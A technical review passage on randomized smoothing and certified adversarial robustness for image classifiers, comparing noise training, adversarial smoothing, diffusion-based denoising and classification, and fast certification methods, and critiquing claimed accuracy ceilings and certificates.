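Smoothing at β = 0.25 gave at least eight of the ten classes 0% accuracy when the networks were trained on clean images, whereas training with noise at that level gave accuracies between 55% and 90%. The paper attributes the difference to noise training enlarging compact classes, which partly offsets the shrinking. The two effects don't cancel exactly, because training and voting optimize different things, and at high noise the enlarged classes can crowd out the others.

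Mohapatra and colleagues also tried averaging the training loss over more noisy copies of each image, to follow the noise-training objective more closely. At noise level 0.25, using ten copies instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 55% to 68%, but fifty copies lowered it to 48%. At noise level 0.5, fifty copies left one class with 0% accuracy. They attribute this to a fundamental problem with noise training. But extra copies don't change the objective, so the collapse looks more like an optimization failure, and these runs are weak evidence about the objective.

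### Fewer labelings that a network can fit

Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, explain the loss of accuracy through the training set. In their model, a noise-trained classifier gives each point the label whose training points have the largest total noise density there. This is the Nadaraya–Watson rule with a threshold, so it depends on the input density, unlike the convolution.

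They prove that there is a critical noise level below which the classifier can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training points. Above it, some assignments become impossible because a point's neighbours can together outweigh it. Suppose three points are at distance 1 from each other, one with label 0 and two with label 1, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation α. At the first point, its own weight is 1 and the other two have a combined weight of 2exp(−1/(2α²)), which exceeds 1 once α is above about 0.85. Their illustration uses nine points in the plane, one of them labelled −1, and noise that is uniform on a disc. Every point keeps its label when the disc has radius 1/8, but at radius 2 three positive neighbours outweigh the negative point.

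To test this on networks, they gave MNIST images random labels, trained with different amounts of noise and repeated the process 30 times. Without noise, the networks fitted all the training labels. As the noise increased, training accuracy fell steadily, while test accuracy stayed around 10%, the same as guessing.

This confirms that noise makes arbitrary labels harder to fit, but the labels of real images aren't arbitrary. Accuracy suffers only if the true labeling is among those that become impossible to fit. The critical noise level can also be far above the levels used in practice. If all the other images in a training set of 50,000 were at distance 10 from a given image, the critical level would be about 2.1, though near-duplicate images would lower it. The theorem alone doesn't explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 already drops between noise levels of 0.25 and 1.00.

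Gao and colleagues also compared networks trained with and without noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ImageNet, with each vote taken over 10,000 noisy copies of the image. As β rose, smoothed networks trained on clean images lost accuracy sharply at a lower noise level than those trained on noisy images. The researchers also attacked noise-trained networks without voting. At relatively small noise levels, these were about as resistant as the smoothed versions, so training provided much of the practical robustness, and voting added a provable guarantee.

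### Training for the certified radius itself

If noise training minimizes the wrong quantity, one remedy is to optimize g directly. Salman and colleagues do this with SmoothAdv, which combines noise with adversarial training. Each step searches for the small perturbation of an image that most reduces the correct class's average probability over noisy copies, then trains f on noisy copies of the perturbed image. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy from Cohen and colleagues' 49% to 56% at radius 0.5, and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.

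*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) avoids the computationally intensive search for perturbations. It replaces the vote shares in the radius formula with averages of the network's predicted probabilities, which makes the radius differentiable. The training loss has one term for g's accuracy and another that rewards a larger radius on images g already classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, the average certified radius rose from 0.49 with plain noise training to 0.73, with almost the same clean accuracy.

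For two Gaussian classes, such methods could not beat noise training with a well-chosen α. This is not guaranteed for images. Both comparisons are with networks trained at α = β, so they don't show how much of the gain a better α alone would have brought.

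## How neural networks approximate the noise-optimal classifier on images

The noise-optimal predictor has a simple formula, but it requires the density of each class, which has no known expression for classes such as photographs of cats. Researchers can instead approximate the predictor by training a network on noisy images, by denoising each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier, or by using a generative model to estimate how probable the noisy image is under each class.

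### Training on noisy images

Cohen and colleagues took the first route in 2019 with a ResNet-50, a network of moderate size. With σ = 0.25 in both training and voting, they certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, and the smoothed classifier got 67% right when nobody attacked it. Larger radii needed more noise. They certified 37% at radius 1 with σ = 0.5 and 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1, while accuracy without an attack fell to 57% and then 44%. They tested 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. (They also certified 19% at radius 2 and list σ = 0.5 for it. At that level 100,000 noisy copies can certify at most 3.81σ = 1.9, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.)

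A perturbation of length 1 is small for a photograph. It could change one pixel value across its whole range, or 1,000 pixel values by 8/255 of that range each.

Networks trained only on clean images do badly in this procedure, mainly because noisy images lie far from clean ones. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, and clean training data barely constrain the network's output at that distance. The votes may then scatter over many classes or favour a wrong one.

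Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared networks trained with and without Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The networks trained only on clean images had sharply lower certified accuracy, which fits Pal and Sulam's finding that training with some noise is better than training with none.

### Removing the noise first

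Noise training usually requires a new network for every noise level, and it makes no use of the accurate classifiers already trained on clean images. In 2020, Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of such a classifier and treats the pair as the base classifier f. The same certificate applies because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any f.

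Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) made the method much stronger by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, usually to generate images from pure noise. Here it takes a single denoising step. Because it is trained to minimize squared error, its output approximates E[X | X_σ = x'], the average clean image given the noisy image x'.

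*Dual Randomized Smoothing* includes this method as a baseline on ImageNet. With σ = 0.5, it classified 74.4% of images correctly without an attack and certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. The certified figures are well above the 49% and 37% from 2019, though much of the improvement may come from scale, since the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, many times more than a ResNet-50. At radius 2, the method needed σ = 1 and certified 24.0%, less than the 28% that Salman and colleagues reached in 2019 by adversarial training on noisy images.

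### When denoising first gives the right decision

Denoising and then applying η doesn't generally give the noise-optimal prediction. For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, however, both approaches always lead to the same decision.

Put the origin at the midpoint of the means, so that the classes are N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ), and write S = Σ + σ²I. Let b be half the noise-optimal log-odds at x', which makes 2η_σ(x') − 1 equal to tanh(b). If the label is 1, the average clean input behind x' is ΣS⁻¹x' + σ²S⁻¹μ. If the label is 0, the sign of the second term flips. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the exact denoiser

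D(x') = ΣS⁻¹x' + tanh(b) σ²S⁻¹μ.

Now apply the clean discriminant to D(x'). The factor Σ⁻¹ in its weights cancels the Σ in the first term, and half the clean log-odds come out as

**b + c·tanh(b), with c = σ²μᵀΣ⁻¹S⁻¹μ.**

The constant c is positive, and tanh(b) has the same sign as b, so the whole expression has the sign of b. The clean discriminant therefore gives the noise-optimal label at every x', for any σ and any priors.

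The probabilities are too extreme, because the second term always pushes the log-odds further from zero. In the two-coordinate example with σ = 0.5, c is 4.05. The noisy input (0.5, −0.2) has a 62% chance of label 1, but the clean rule applied directly to it gives 0.1%. The denoiser moves the input to (0.45, 0.04), where the clean rule gives label 1 a probability of 92%. This overconfidence doesn't affect randomized smoothing, which counts only the winning label on each noisy copy.

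The agreement depends on the shape of the classes. Suppose label 1 occurs at −1 and at +1, with probability 0.3 each, and label 0 occurs at 0 with probability 0.4. If the noisy input is x' = 0, symmetry makes the denoised value exactly 0, where the clean label is 0. But the two points with label 1 have a combined weight of 0.6·exp(−1/(2σ²)), against 0.4 for label 0, so label 1 is more likely once σ exceeds about 1.11. Classifying the denoised value then gives the less likely label, because −1 and +1 average to 0.

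At σ = 1.5, the noise-optimal rule outputs 1 for every input and is wrong 40% of the time. A rule that denoises x' and then copies the label of the nearest of the three points outputs 0 whenever x' is between −2.28 and 2.28, and it is wrong 52% of the time.

One remedy is to sample clean inputs from the distribution of X given x', instead of averaging them, and then average the clean classifier's probabilities. This gives η_σ by definition, but each sample takes many steps of a diffusion model. Another remedy is to retrain the classifier on denoised inputs. This works in principle because an exact denoiser loses no information if the clean inputs vary in every direction. By the slope identity from the section on the smallest achievable error, the derivative of D is the covariance of X given x', divided by σ². This matrix is then positive definite, so two different noisy inputs never have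 the same denoised value, and the best classifier for denoised inputs is as good as the best classifier for noisy ones. In the three-point example, the retrained classifier would learn that a denoised value of 0 more often comes from label 1.

A denoised image is an average of possible clean images, so it tends to be blurrier than the photographs a classifier is usually trained on. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* describes a test in which fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images, with the rest of the system unchanged, raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 54.6% to 60.6% at radius 0.5 and from 40.4% to 48.0% at radius 1. Fine-tuning corrects for both the blur that even an ideal denoiser produces and the mistakes of a real one, so the test can't separate the two effects.

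### Estimating each class's noisy density

The third route uses the class-by-class formula for η_σ directly. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, start from a diffusion model that takes a class label as input. The model should remove noise from a picture of a dog more accurately with the label "dog" than with the label "truck". A weighted sum of the denoising errors over many noise levels gives a lower bound on the log-density of the image under the given class (the evidence lower bound, or ELBO). Chen and colleagues substitute these bounds for the log-densities in Bayes' rule, with equal priors. The decision is noise-optimal if the gap between the bound and the true log-density is the same for every class.

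Earlier diffusion classifiers handled only clean images. Chen and colleagues prove that such a classifier's output can't change faster than a fixed rate. This certifies a radius, but the radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged only 0.156 in their tests. Randomized smoothing requires a classifier that handles noisy images, so they built two.

The exact version adds further noise to a noisy image x' and, for each pair of neighbouring noise levels, predicts the less noisy image from the noisier one in two ways. One uses x' itself and has a closed form, and the other uses the diffusion model's prediction under the assumed class. The method picks the class with the smallest weighted sum of squared differences between the two. "Exact" refers to the closed form, and the total is still only a bound. Chen and colleagues also say they cannot determine the best weights theoretically.

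The approximate version first denoises x'. It then adds noise of various strengths to the denoised image, denoises again under each assumed class, and measures how far the results are from the first denoised image. This bounds a different quantity, the average log-density over fresh noisy copies of the denoised image. Chen and colleagues describe it as an ensemble of exact classifiers that needs only one extra run of the network.

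They certified 512 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies each and compared the results with published figures for other methods, including DensePure, a denoise-then-classify method by Xiao and colleagues:

| Base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, clean classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 73.8% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
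| DensePure | 76.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then diffusion classifier | 68.8% | 41.2% | 25.6% |
| Exact version, 100 noise levels | 77.4% | 35.7% | 24.4% |
| Approximate version, 100 noise levels | 80.7% | 50.8% | 35.2% |
| Approximate version, 1,000 noise levels | 82.2% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The approximate version also certified 70.7% at radius 0.5, about six points more than DensePure. Its lead disappears as the radius grows, and MACER, which trains a network directly for a large radius, reaches 38.0% at radius 1. The exact version is closer to the theory but does worse than plain denoising at radii 0.75 and 1. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the weights and the lack of an ensemble, and the method also uses the ELBO as a substitute for the density.

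Scoring every class separately also takes a lot of computation. With ten classes, 1,000 noise levels and 10,000 noisy copies, one image takes 100 million runs of the network. (The paper gives a billion, which doesn't match its own formula.) Chen and colleagues cut this by about a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10, mainly by using the same noise for every class, so that an unusually hard noise sample raises all the errors together and the comparison stays fair. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they also discard unlikely classes early. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with only 1,000 copies per image, they certified 38.3% at radius 0.5 and 32.8% at radius 1. On the same images, the method of Carlini and colleagues certified 30.7% at radius 0.5, but with a small classifier and no extra data, far from its full-size form.

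A much simpler density model can work if a pretrained encoder first turns images into features whose classes are roughly Gaussian. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) takes this approach and applies the Bayes classifier for Gaussian classes to the features. The classifier again has a closed form, but a radius in feature space implies one in pixel space only if one can bound how much the encoder stretches distances.

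### A claimed ceiling of 67.49% on CIFAR-10

Overlapping classes might explain why certified accuracy has grown slowly, if they limit every classifier. Zhang and Sun calculate such a limit for CIFAR-10. They conclude that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% when an adversary can change every pixel value by up to 2/255. They report that the best published result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

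The calculation replaces the adversary with random noise. It spreads each class density evenly over the allowed perturbations and labels each point with the class that is most likely after the spreading. It then spreads those labels over the same perturbations. Any point that receives two labels counts as an error, and elsewhere the calculation uses the ordinary Bayes error of the spread-out classes.

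This counts the perturbation twice, so the result isn't a valid upper limit. Suppose class 0 is at 0, class 1 is at 1, both are equally common, and the adversary can move an input by up to 0.4. A threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly under every allowed perturbation, so certified accuracy can be 100%. Zhang and Sun's calculation first spreads the classes over −0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 1.4, then gives both labels to everything between 0.2 and 0.8. A quarter of the spread-out inputs lie in that range, so the calculation gives an upper limit of 75%.

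Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 figure is that Zhang and Sun obtained the class densities by kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump on each training image and adds the bumps up. This is the same as adding input noise to the training set, with the bump as the noise density. In 3,072 dimensions, wide bumps make any two classes overlap and narrow bumps leave every training image isolated, so the calculated overlap depends heavily on the choice of bump width, which has nothing to do with photographs.

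Yang and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are far apart compared with the perturbations usually studied. If every two images of different classes are further apart than twice the allowed perturbation, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest image is perfectly robust. This shows what is possible in principle, but nobody can build that classifier from a finite training set.

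Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression destroy information, so some images have no certain label. They note that human annotators who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed on more than a third of the images. This is a fair point against perfect separation, but it explains little of the ceiling. By their own estimate, the Bayes error on clean CIFAR-10 images is at most 5.2%, far below the 32.5% that the ceiling requires.

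The results of Chen and colleagues also appear to exceed the 67.49% limit. They certified 70.7% of 512 images at radius 0.5. That radius covers any change of up to 2/255 in each of the 3,072 pixel values, since such a change has a length of at most 0.435. The standard error is about two percentage points, so this result alone isn't enough to reject the limit. Together with the example of the two points, though, it leaves little reason to believe the limit is real. For a known distribution, the pairing argument of Bhagoji and colleagues gives the correct limit.

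### Certification without thousands of noisy copies

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and accuracy was still 65%, though the procedure abstained on 12% of images. Certification is still slow on newer hardware because the networks have grown too. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, certifying one image with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 copies took 14 seconds, or 23 seconds when the noise level was chosen separately for each image. On ImageNet, this adaptive version certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1, less than the simpler method with σ fixed at 0.5. But the same system also certified 17.0% at radius 2, where the fixed noise level certifies none.

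*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids noise altogether by building a network whose output provably can't move further than its input does. The top class's lead over the runner-up then gives a certified radius in a single run, without the chance of failure that comes with sampling. Earlier networks of this kind stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt was scaled to two billion parameters. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 was 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind, but diffusion-based smoothing certifies more than twice as many images at that radius. On CIFAR-10, with extra training images from a diffusion model, its certified accuracy was 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at radius 0.42.

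Another option is to keep smoothing and weaken the promise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes a cheap test, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. A set of unlabelled images calibrates the threshold so that, on average over future images, the test approves at most 5% whose predictions an adversary has flipped. On ImageNet with a ResNet, radius 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the usual procedure ran the network 2,000 times per image and certified 70.1% of predictions, counting wrong ones too. The cheap test approved 56.1% with 51 runs, of which 50 were for choosing the label. Falling back on the full procedure whenever the test refused brought the share to 72.4% with 829 runs. (For correct predictions only, the full procedure certified 56.1%, against 41.2% for LipNeXt at the same radius.)

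The 5% is an average over images like those in the calibration set, not a guarantee for any particular image. An attacker who can choose which images to submit could look for ones on which the test fails.

Lin and colleagues try to remove the sampling and the need for noise training. They replace the network near x with a linear approximation, work out how Gaussian noise would spread its outputs, and sample from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing, and a theoretical justification for the certificates. But their confidence bound covers only the sampling from the fitted distribution, while the theorem of Cohen and colleagues needs a bound on the real vote share. The approximation also assumes short noise vectors, and noise with σ = 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image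 has a length of nearly 14. Ordinary sampling measures the real share quite precisely, so if the approximation gives a much larger share for the same network, the certified radius applies to the approximation and may not hold for g.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracies on ImageNet of 55.6% at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1, using a network that contains its own random noise. The certificate assumes that because each block at most doubles distances, the whole network does too. But these factors multiply, so ten blocks could increase a distance 1,024-fold, and the certified radii don't follow from the argument. The baseline figures are also questionable. The paper lists a certified accuracy of 48.7% at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 0.5 for noise training with σ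 = 0.25, but Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5.
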